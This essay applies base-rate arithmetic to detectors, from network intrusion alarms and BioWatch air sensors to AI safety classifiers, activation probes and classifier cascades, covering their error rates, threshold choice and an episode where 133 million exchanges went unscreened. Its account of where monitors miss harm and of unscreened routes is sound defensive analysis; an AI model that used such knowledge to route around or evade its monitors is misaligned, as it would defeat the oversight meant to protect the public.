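Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that monitors a computer network for intrusions. He imagined a small site with a few dozen machines and one security officer. The machines produce a million log records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

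With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the officer gets two true alarms and one false alarm a day, so 66% of alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure falls to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends less on how well it recognises intrusions than on how well it avoids false alarms.

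He required a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 because he doubted that people would keep responding to alarms that are mostly wrong. No one had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device even before half of its alarms are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers write more records while intrusions need not increase as quickly.

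Axelsson then compared his requirement with three published evaluations of detectors. Several systems, including every one that flagged unusual behaviour, had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, and most of these looked for known attack patterns. He treated the results as provisional because, in the evaluation with simulated traffic, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new, and the harmless traffic may have been too uniform to trigger many false alarms.

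The replies concern the inputs and what people do with an alarm, not Bayes' rule. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate and that his ten-record unit was somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that the site has 24 users and the detector assesses each user's whole day. If the two intrusions involve different accounts, the base rate is one in 12 instead of one in 50,000. The detector can then wrongly flag 4.5% of harmless user-days and still match Axelsson's result that 66% of alarms are real. With 22 harmless user-days, that is about one false alarm a day, the same as before. A larger unit helps only if a full day of activity separates intruders from ordinary users better than ten records do. It may well, but the alarm then comes at the end of the day.

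*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes the base-rate problem as given and analyses policies that set a waiting time before anyone acts on a signal, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why waiting can help. Suppose that one account in a million is malicious in everything it sends, and that the detector from the worked example screens them all. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800, so after one flag they are still only about 1 to 556. If the account's next exchange is flagged too, and the errors are independent, the odds rise to about 3 to 1 that the account is malicious. The drawback of waiting is that a malicious user gets a second exchange, and for some requests one answer is all the user needs.

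Security practitioners have mostly tried to improve the detector. A post on Axelsson's paper from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends more accurate logs and finely tuned detection rules. These measures work where attacks follow a recognisable pattern. They also assume that Axelsson's main point is correct, since both aim to reduce false alarms.

The AI detector in the worked example is poor by his standard. Its false-positive rate is 50 times his limit, and its target is 20 times rarer than the intrusions he considered.

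### BioWatch

Two American programmes have tested air for biological weapons for years, so the arithmetic can be compared with their results. Both use PCR rather than biosensors in the strict sense, but like biosensor monitoring, they repeatedly run the same test for something that is almost never there.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003 to give early warning of a germ attack on a city. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how it works. About 600 collectors in more than 30 areas draw air through filters, and staff take the filters to a laboratory, generally once a day. The laboratory runs one PCR test for each of five dangerous agents. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other stretches of that agent's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result",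 12 to 36 hours after the agent reaches the filter.

From 2003 through 2014, laboratories declared 149 of these results. None had any link to an attack or a threat to public health.

Nobody seems to have published a full official count of the tests. Judicial Watch, a campaign group critical of the programme, quotes DHS as saying that laboratories had run more than 7 million. That number probably counts individual PCR tests rather than filters, because 600 collectors using one filter a day would produce only about 219,000 filters a year, or 2.6 million in 12 years. By this rough estimate, one filter in 18,000 gave a false alarm, though this ignores the smaller network of the first two years. Every alarm was false even though this rate implies a specificity above 99.99%.

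The programme averaged one alarm a month, which works out to one every two to three years for a typical city and one every 48 years for a single collector. The alarms were not spread evenly over time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012), federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms through 2008, which leaves about 93 for the following years.

All 149 came from the tests for *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. GAO reports that most came from the *Francisella* tests and that experts attribute them to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were in city air. Jeff Runge, a former chief medical officer at DHS, told a 2013 workshop that the collectors had found *Brucella* in the air around county fairs and more *Francisella*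 during droughts, according to the National Academies' *Overview of the BioWatch Program* (2014).

Officials disagreed about whether these were false positives. At the same workshop, BioWatch's manager, Michael Walter, maintained that the programme had never had one, because the DNA that the laboratories reported was on the filters. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called all 149 false positives, and the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) noted that this contradicted what DHS had told the public. Walter's claim is defensible if the target is a stretch of DNA. If the target is a dangerous germ, most of the alarms were false, and if it is an attack, all of them were. A health official deciding whether to evacuate a building needs to know about the germ and the attack. AI monitoring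 has the same ambiguity, because a classifier may correctly detect that an exchange concerns nerve agents but wrongly infer that the user intends harm.

The alarms did provide some evidence that the equipment works. In the National Academies' *Potential Technologies for the BioWatch Program* (2014), Paul Schaudies, who runs a company that makes detection tests, called them the best real-world proof that BioWatch can collect and detect organisms at very low concentrations. He attributed the failure to the PCR test rather than the system around it.

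BioWatch also shows that a second test adds little when it shares the first test's weakness. All 149 alarms had passed both stages. According to the National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018), the second stage uses at least three DNA signatures, and for most agents three must react. These matches are not fully independent evidence, because related bacteria share much of their DNA, so a relative that matches one signature is more likely to match the others. A confirming test based on something other than DNA would be more independent. David Tilles of Northrop Grumman, a maker of detection systems, warned at the 2013 workshop that adding such a test would be expensive and could cause more misses, since a real attack would have to trigger both kinds of test.

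DHS made several changes to reduce the false alarms. In August 2011 it adopted a stricter criterion for a positive PCR result. It then added screening tests that look for different DNA and, in December 2012, tests designed to tell dangerous *Francisella* from harmless relatives. It had already dropped *Brucella* in 2008 for other reasons. After the last change there were no alarms through 2014. All 149 fell in the ten years from 2003 through 2012, about 15 a year, and at that rate two years without any would be very unlikely by chance. But GAO points to large, unexplained swings in earlier years and did not test whether the changes caused the drop. The stricter criterion may also make the system more likely to miss an attack.

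Nobody knows how likely BioWatch is to miss an attack. There were no known attacks in its 12 years of operation, so there are no true positives from which to measure its sensitivity directly. DHS cannot release live anthrax in a city, so it has relied on chamber tests, harmless substitutes and computer models. GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. When no attack has happened, every alarm is false, even from a very specific test, so BioWatch's predictive value of zero doesn't show that it would fail in an attack.

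A faster system would not necessarily be better. DHS spent years on an automatic device that would have tested the air every four to six hours, then cancelled it in 2014. At the same error rate per test, testing several times a day instead of once would produce several times as many false alarms, and local health officials told GAO that they expected an increase. The benefit of speed also depends on how quickly authorities respond. In a model GAO cites, detecting an anthrax attack after two days and taking ten days to distribute medicine leads to more deaths than detecting it after five days and distributing the medicine in two.

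### The Postal Service's anthrax detectors

In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The Postal Service responded with the Biohazard Detection System, an automatic PCR laboratory attached to the machines that sort and postmark letters. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Biohazard Detection System Consumables* (2006), the system tests the air around a machine once an hour and looks only for anthrax. The machine cannot start sorting unless the detector is on.

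The delay is much shorter than in BioWatch, and the response can be much narrower. Tilles, whose company runs the monitoring centre for the system, told the 2013 workshop that a machine may process 30,000 to 40,000 letters during one hour's sample. After an alarm, the Postal Service can trace and isolate those letters.

Tilles also reported that the system had run more than 11 million tests without a false positive. The number of tests is plausible, since the Inspector General found in 2006 that an average of 946 machines were in use, each running 6.9 tests a day, or about 2 million tests a year. The claim of zero false positives has weaker support because it comes from the contractor, and the 2006 audit concerned the cost of supplies and did not count alarms. DHS also reported zero false positives for BioWatch, using a definition that CDC rejected.

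The system can also return an inconclusive result, which is neither positive nor negative. *Biohazard Detection System Deployment Resumes* (U.S. Postal Service, 2004) explains that the agency had paused installation because some tests were "inconclusive" and had to be run again. Repeating such tests before raising an alarm can avoid some false alarms, but it delays the result.

If none of the 11 million tests gave a false positive, they support a false-positive rate below about one in 3.7 million, at least 200 times lower than the estimate for BioWatch. The Inspector General calculated that about two of each machine's daily tests were unnecessary, mainly because the detector kept running while the machine was not processing mail. Those tests are weaker evidence, because air beside an idle machine reveals little about how the detector handles paper dust.

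As with BioWatch, a record without false positives is no evidence of sensitivity, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have the same record. The Postal Service did more to gather evidence of sensitivity, working with an Army laboratory to test the system under simulated operating conditions.

### Why the two records differ

The choice of target probably explains most of the difference. The postal system tests only for anthrax, while BioWatch tests for several organisms, and the tests for two of them produced all of its false alarms. Its anthrax tests never produced an alarm, even in outdoor air. If BioWatch had tested only for anthrax, it would have had no false alarms through 2014, the same as the postal system.

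A detector's surroundings matter too. BioWatch collectors stand mostly outdoors, where the air carries soil, pollen and bacteria from farm animals, and this background caused the program's *Francisella* problem. The postal detectors sample indoor air right next to high-speed mail equipment, which CDC says can throw spores from a letter into the air. They probably get a stronger signal than a collector that has to pick up a thin cloud blowing across a city.

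The Postal Service also learned more about the background before it relied on the alarms. It ran the system at a Baltimore plant for about a year and then planned 30-day trials at 14 other sites. CIDRAP News' *Postal Service to test anthrax detection systems at 14 sites* reports that the trials were to include areas where anthrax might occur naturally because of livestock. DHS, by contrast, installed the first BioWatch collectors within 80 days of the president's announcement and discovered the harmless relatives through false alarms.

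The worked example has 10 million exchanges and 9 true flags a day. BioWatch's estimated error rate would add about 570 false flags a day, for a predictive value below 2%. The postal limit of one in 3.7 million would add at most three, for a predictive value of at least 75%. A classifier for one narrow, well-defined harm might approach the postal record. A general monitor for dangerous requests is more like BioWatch, because students, doctors and novelists ask many questions that resemble the harmful ones.

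## How detectors screen AI outputs

A monitor for dangerous requests must flag almost no harmless exchanges, and it must be cheap enough to run on all of them. Checking every exchange with a second, equally capable language model could double a company's costs, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Companies therefore use smaller, specialised detectors first and run more expensive ones only on suspicious cases.

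### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which Anthropic produces from a constitution, a written list of what the classifier should flag and what it should allow. A language model turns these rules into example prompts and responses. If the rules prove too broad, the company can rewrite them, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company did this for its Fable 5 model.

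*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a publicly downloadable constitutional classifier from Astroware AI. Its constitution has 46 policies, 29 for harmful requests and 17 for harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in total. The developers used the constitution to build a collection of about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages.

For every harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless twins, which keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the intent. A request for software that steals passwords might be paired with one from a teacher who wants to explain how such software works. Without twins, a classifier could get most of its training examples right by flagging words such as "malware", and would then flag the teacher's request too. A food test must likewise ignore harmless relatives of its target during validation, but the classifier also learns from its twins.

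A classifier tested on prompts written by a language model can look more accurate than it is in use, because those prompts tend to be tidier and more uniform than what people type. Anthropic's researchers run a classifier on WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and set its threshold so that it flags 0.1% of them.

Thapa and Chen also set their threshold with clean samples, but they had too few to count how often a clean sample would cross it. With a large set of conversations, researchers can count how many cross the threshold. However, WildChat may include some harmful requests, whereas the chicken samples were known to be clean. WildChat also has different users from Anthropic, so a threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat may flag a larger or smaller share of Anthropic's traffic.

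### Reading the prompt and response together

Anthropic's earlier system, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier could not see the prompt, although the meaning of a response often depends on it. "Filter it again and let it dry" could be advice about cheese or about a poison. If the user has asked the model to call a chemical a food flavouring, the response may look like a recipe. A prompt can also be misleading on its own. A user can scatter a request through a long, harmless-looking text, and the request may become recognisable only once the model starts to answer.

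*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone. As the model generates its response, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with all the earlier text and can stop the response partway. The system stores its work on the earlier text to avoid repeating it for each batch.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair because it reads responses with a larger model. The researchers set both systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the exchange classifier flagged 0.038% of traffic and the pair flagged 0.073%. Reading responses in context may have prevented some false flags, but the two systems guarded different models, so their traffic may also have differed.

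### Scoring each token with a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which carry information about what the text means so far. The model has to compute them anyway to write its answer, so a detector that reuses them adds very little cost. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

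score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A standard formula converts the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means a 50% probability, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −4 means about 2%.

Anthropic's probe reads the activations of every layer. For a mid-sized open model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

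Scores for single tokens are noisy. A word such as "anthrax" in a history essay could produce a high score for one token, and a system that acted on it would stop the whole answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose that the threshold is 2, that harmless tokens score −4, and that one stray token scores 10. The average is

(15 × (−4) + 10) / 16 = −3.1

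which is far below the threshold. If the text really turns harmful and each new token scores 3, the average crosses the threshold after 14 harmful tokens, or about ten English words. Averaging thus reduces false alarms at the price of a short delay, like the air sensor that waits for a second positive test. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which needs only one stored number.

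Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token without seeing the rest of the exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm. The researchers instead weight each token by the exponential of its averaged score, so a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect, so the probe learns to avoid such alarms.

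The choice of averaging method matters more for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to the company's Gemini model. They tested the probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and on similar prompts with a harmful request inserted.

| How the probe combined its scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
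|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest single-token scores, worst version | 82% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the score of a harmful sentence so much that the probe misses it. Taking the highest single scores creates hundreds of thousands of chances for a false alarm, which is again the problem of repeated testing. The third method avoids both failures. The probes in the table also differ in other ways, so the averaging method may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports Anthropic's choice to average over a short stretch of text.

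Training a probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

### How many examples a probe needs

Activations differ from one model to the next, so a company must train a new probe for every model it releases. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) investigated whether developers can predict how well a new probe will work. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples.

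Wu and Wei's six sets of examples consist of pairs that differ in only a few words. In one pair, one user asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the other asks which makes passable stage money. They measured a probe's error as how often it scores a random negative example above a random positive one. The error is 0.5 for a probe that guesses and 0 for a perfect probe.

With plenty of examples, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the monitored model. Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. For probes that tell true statements from false ones in the Qwen2.5 family, with N billion parameters, the floor is

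floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With D training examples, the error is

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the error floor is about 0.10. A probe trained on 10,000 examples should have an error of about 0.14, and about 1,200 examples are enough to bring the error halfway down from guessing to the floor. The formulas' constants vary with the task and the model family. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

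The formulas can also help developers choose a probe design. A simple probe that reads only the last token does better with few training examples, while one like Anthropic's, which has far more weights to learn, does better with many. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the formulas predicted that the larger probe would overtake the simpler one at 9,300 examples, and it did so at 9,100.

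This measure of error covers every threshold, though, but a monitor on live traffic uses a single, very strict one. The lowest error that Wu and Wei report for the true-or-false task on Qwen2.5 is 0.056. If the scores of positive and negative examples followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with that error, set to flag 0.05% of negative examples, would catch only about 15% of positive ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and these pairs are unusually hard to tell apart. Developers who know a probe's overall error still have to measure its sensitivity at the threshold they intend to use.

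### Combining cheap and expensive detectors

The first detector in a cascade takes little compute to run. It can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a check by the second, more accurate detector. But the second detector never checks outputs that the first one misses, so the cascade cannot be more sensitive than its first stage. Developers therefore set the first detector's threshold low.

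Anthropic's researchers first tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one reads all traffic, using about 33% of the compute the larger one would need to do the same. It passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, which brings the total to 43%. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so it was the obvious part to make more efficient.

A probe then replaced the smaller classifier. It uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls eightfold, to about 0.055. The newer system uses about forty times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because it also has an updated classifier and more efficient software.

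| System | Computing cost | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computing requirements in the table are relative to those of the separate classifiers. The earlier system's classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, according to the 2025 paper on that system. If Anthropic's newer version of the system added as much, the cascade with a probe would add less than 1%.

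The second stage's final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Combining them helps most if they make different mistakes, which is plausible because the probe uses activations and the classifier uses text. On about 7,000 exchanges designed to elicit harmful information, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This is good evidence that they miss different harmful exchanges, but weaker evidence that their false alarms differ, because those come from ordinary traffic. Shared false alarms are a concern because BioWatch's second stage failed by repeating those of the first.

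In Google DeepMind's cascade, Kramár and colleagues use the probe's score alone to flag a prompt when the score is very high or clear it when the score is very low. Only prompts with middling scores go to a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, checks every case the probe flags as suspicious before blocking it.

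OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for biological threats. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the text with a list of threat categories and determines whether the user may see it. The list separates help with weapons from risky dual-use work, such as modifying a virus, and from general scientific explanations. The monitor covers the user's messages, the final answer, and the requests the AI agent sends to outside tools.

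By July 2026 OpenAI had extended the design to cybersecurity and added probes, which it calls activation classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that when a probe detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs. If the check finds nothing wrong, the answer continues, so a false alarm from the probe causes a short wait instead of a refusal.

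### A month on live traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran its cascade in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received, so the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. At those rates, 10 million exchanges a day would lead to about 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 flags.

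*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this rate with 0.38% for the earlier system, a figure from the 2025 paper that is almost eight times as high. But the researchers' own version of the earlier system flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the cascade. The cascade's rate is slightly higher than those of the two systems that came between, and its clearest advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

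A flag rate is also easy to mistake for a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a detector flags, while the flag rate is the share of all exchanges that it flags, harmful ones included. Very different detectors can therefore have the same flag rate. On each of the three invented days below, a detector flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, or 0.05%.

| Harmful exchanges that day | Correct flags | False flags | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
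|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4,991 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 0.05% |
| 50,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 9% | 0.005% |

All three detectors have the same flag rate, even though the second is useless and the third misses 45,500 harmful exchanges. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, because at worst every flag is wrong. Anthropic's figure therefore shows that the cascade disturbs few users, but it doesn't show how much harm the cascade misses.

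Anthropic could estimate the false-positive rate by having people read a sample of the flagged exchanges. Estimating sensitivity is far harder because it requires finding harmful exchanges among the 99.95% that the system did not flag. Anthropic's main evidence about misses comes from adversarial tests, in which the cascade with a probe had fewer serious failures per attempt than the three other systems.

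### Measured error rates

OpenAI published the recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value) of its 2025 biology monitor. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so about one in three of its flags in the test was wrong.

Multiplying the topic classifier's 96.0% by the reasoning monitor's 83.8% gives an estimate of about 80% for the whole system's sensitivity, but the two figures come from different tests. OpenAI tested the classifier on data meant to resemble ordinary traffic and counted how much of the biology it recognised, harmful or not. It tested the monitor on deliberately hard cases, including exchanges that an earlier version had missed. The monitor might do better than 83.8% on typical harmful requests.

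The precision figures are even harder to apply to live traffic. The same precision would mean that the reasoning monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless hard cases if half of the hard cases were harmful, but 11% if only a fifth were. Harmful requests are much rarer in live traffic than in either scenario, which lowers precision, but most harmless requests are also much easier to recognise, which raises it.

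For the GPT-5.6 system, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, again on difficult examples. The results table doesn't include precision, and a system that flagged everything would have 100% recall. In the same table, the system caught 74.9% of harmful cybersecurity prompts and 79.8% of harmful cybersecurity responses. If these were independent checks on the same exchanges, at least one would catch about 95% of them, instead of 80.6%. Requests that get past the prompt check are probably also more likely to get past the response check.

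Kramár and colleagues report that their preferred probe's error rates varied widely with the kind of prompt. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. The last figure is rough, because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of just 61 conversations. The probe also missed 8.6% of short harmful requests and 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns.

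A probe with a low false-positive rate on general coding may have a rate ten times higher on questions from security professionals, which is the AI counterpart of a matrix effect. A single false-positive rate for all traffic hides this difference because most traffic has nothing to do with security.

The error rates of *HaloGuard 1.0* also depend on the test. Across seven public test sets, its smaller version wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed an average of 9.5% of harmful ones. At that rate, 10 million harmless exchanges a day would produce about 430,000 false flags, too many for people to review. The real number would probably be lower, because test sets contain far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does.

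### Traffic that no detector reads

Software can read every exchange instead of a sample, and OpenAI runs its two-tier monitor on all conversations with its GPT-5.6 models. With a later model, OpenAI also began checking for misbehaviour by the model itself whenever customers use it with outside tools, which takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

Even a detector that screens every exchange can check only part of each one. Google DeepMind's published probes and HaloGuard read only prompts, so they cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. OpenAI's probes run on the two larger GPT-5.6 models but not on the smallest one. Companies also cannot screen what people do with models they download and run on their own computers.

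A detector can also be switched off without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biology classifiers had not screened about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people, most of them contractors, had used the company's models on platforms that collect human feedback for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on these platforms, so reviewers received no record of the exchanges that the classifiers should have caught.

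Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and the report acknowledged that many vendors could not have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker from getting hired. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate prepared answers.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written on the platforms in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the transcripts from safeguard tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clear misuse.

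This makes serious harm unlikely, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion, partly because most of the conversations were short. But staff read only the transcripts that the model had marked, so they would not have seen anything it missed, which is the usual weakness of a cascade. Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered gaps were now more likely. It raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low" because its report that month had not considered the feedback platforms.

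A gap in coverage lowers the sensitivity of the whole system:

overall sensitivity = share of harmful exchanges that reach the detector × detector's sensitivity

The first factor is the share of harmful exchanges that are screened, which can differ greatly from the share of all traffic that is screened. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity screens 99% of a company's traffic, but half of the harmful exchanges are in the other 1%, the company catches only 45% of the harmful exchanges. People who want to misuse a model have a reason to look for the unscreened part.

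Older detectors have simple protections against this kind of failure. The Postal Service's sorting machines cannot start without their anthrax detector, and Thapa and Chen's positive control would reveal a dead sensor at once. An AI company could run a positive control by regularly sending, through every route into its models, a prompt that its classifiers should block. On the feedback platforms, the first such prompt would have revealed the problem in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful exchanges past a working classifier, and therefore recommends thorough end-to-end tests.

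A food producer who samples at random can calculate how much contamination the tests might have missed. Anthropic could not use its results from screened traffic to estimate what had happened in the unscreened exchanges, because these all came from one group of users, with its own tasks and vetting, rather than from a random sample of traffic.

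## Where to set the threshold

A company that runs a detector on live traffic has to choose the score at which the system acts. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a detector gives harmless exchanges an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A better detector gives harmful exchanges an average score of 4.

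| Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged by either detector | Harmful exchanges caught by the first detector | Harmful exchanges caught by the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 50% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector to another point on its curve. A better detector has a higher curve, with more sensitivity at the same false-positive rate.

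Users can't easily tell these two changes apart. Suppose a company starts with the first detector at a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms by 86%, but increases the share of harmful exchanges the detector misses from 2.3% to 15.9%. If the company also switches to the better detector, it gets the same cut in false alarms while the miss rate stays at 2.3%. Users would notice the same drop in false alarms in both cases, so the difference would show up only if someone measured the misses.

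A company can also reduce flags by changing its rules. If it starts to permit a kind of request it used to block, flags fall even if the detector is no better at recognising other requests. The error rates from before and after the change are then not comparable, because they are measured against different rules.

If a detector is poor enough at distinguishing harmful from legitimate use, no threshold will make it useful. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biology software company LatchBio tested publicly available classifiers on 33 dangerous tasks, such as work with disguised pathogen genomes, and 40 legitimate research tasks. The classifiers were poor at flagging the dangerous tasks and blocked legitimate research. A stricter threshold would block more research, and a looser one would let through more of the dangerous tasks.

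### The cost of each error

The best point on the curve depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

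which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should flag any exchange that is more likely to be harmful than harmless. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag any exchange with a probability of harm above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. That includes an exchange that is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

The probability p depends on the base rate as well as the score. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, the odds of harm before any test are about one to a million. To reach odds of one to 10,000, a score has to be 100 times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones. For the first detector in the table, that means a score just above 3. Other costs give very different thresholds:

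| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 49% | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 93% | 670,000 |

Even if a missed harm counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, the best threshold misses half of the harmful exchanges. Harm is so rare that catching more of it would add too many false alarms to be worthwhile. With the better detector, the company would catch 80% of harmful exchanges and raise only about 8,100 false alarms.

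A company could treat biology questions separately, since harmful requests are probably more common among them than in overall traffic. If more than one biology question in 10,001 is harmful and the detector cannot separate the harmful ones from the rest, the company should block all biology questions.

The expected harm from a miss is hard to estimate because one answer rarely causes an attack by itself. It depends on how much damage an attack would do and how much more likely the answer makes one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial used models from mid-2025 and found no statistically significant benefit overall, with signs of one on some steps. Many participants in both groups failed to complete the work, which made a benefit harder to detect. Anthropic,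 however, concluded from its own assessments that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. The trial is weak evidence against that conclusion because it tested older models and novices, while Anthropic was also worried about well-resourced experts.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. Someone whose question goes to a slightly weaker model may hardly notice, while an automated task that receives an error message may stop halfway. If the question was about a vaccine, the delay may also affect patients. False alarms mostly harm users, while a catastrophic miss would mostly harm the public, so the two groups have reason to prefer different thresholds.

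### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but could probably speed up a well-resourced team that already had expertise.

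A year earlier, the company had aimed to block much less. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes it as trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic's older classifiers covered a small set of questions related to biological weapons, while the new ones covered biology and chemistry as topics. The main change was therefore in the rules, although Anthropic also built new detectors. According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and left improvements in precision for later.

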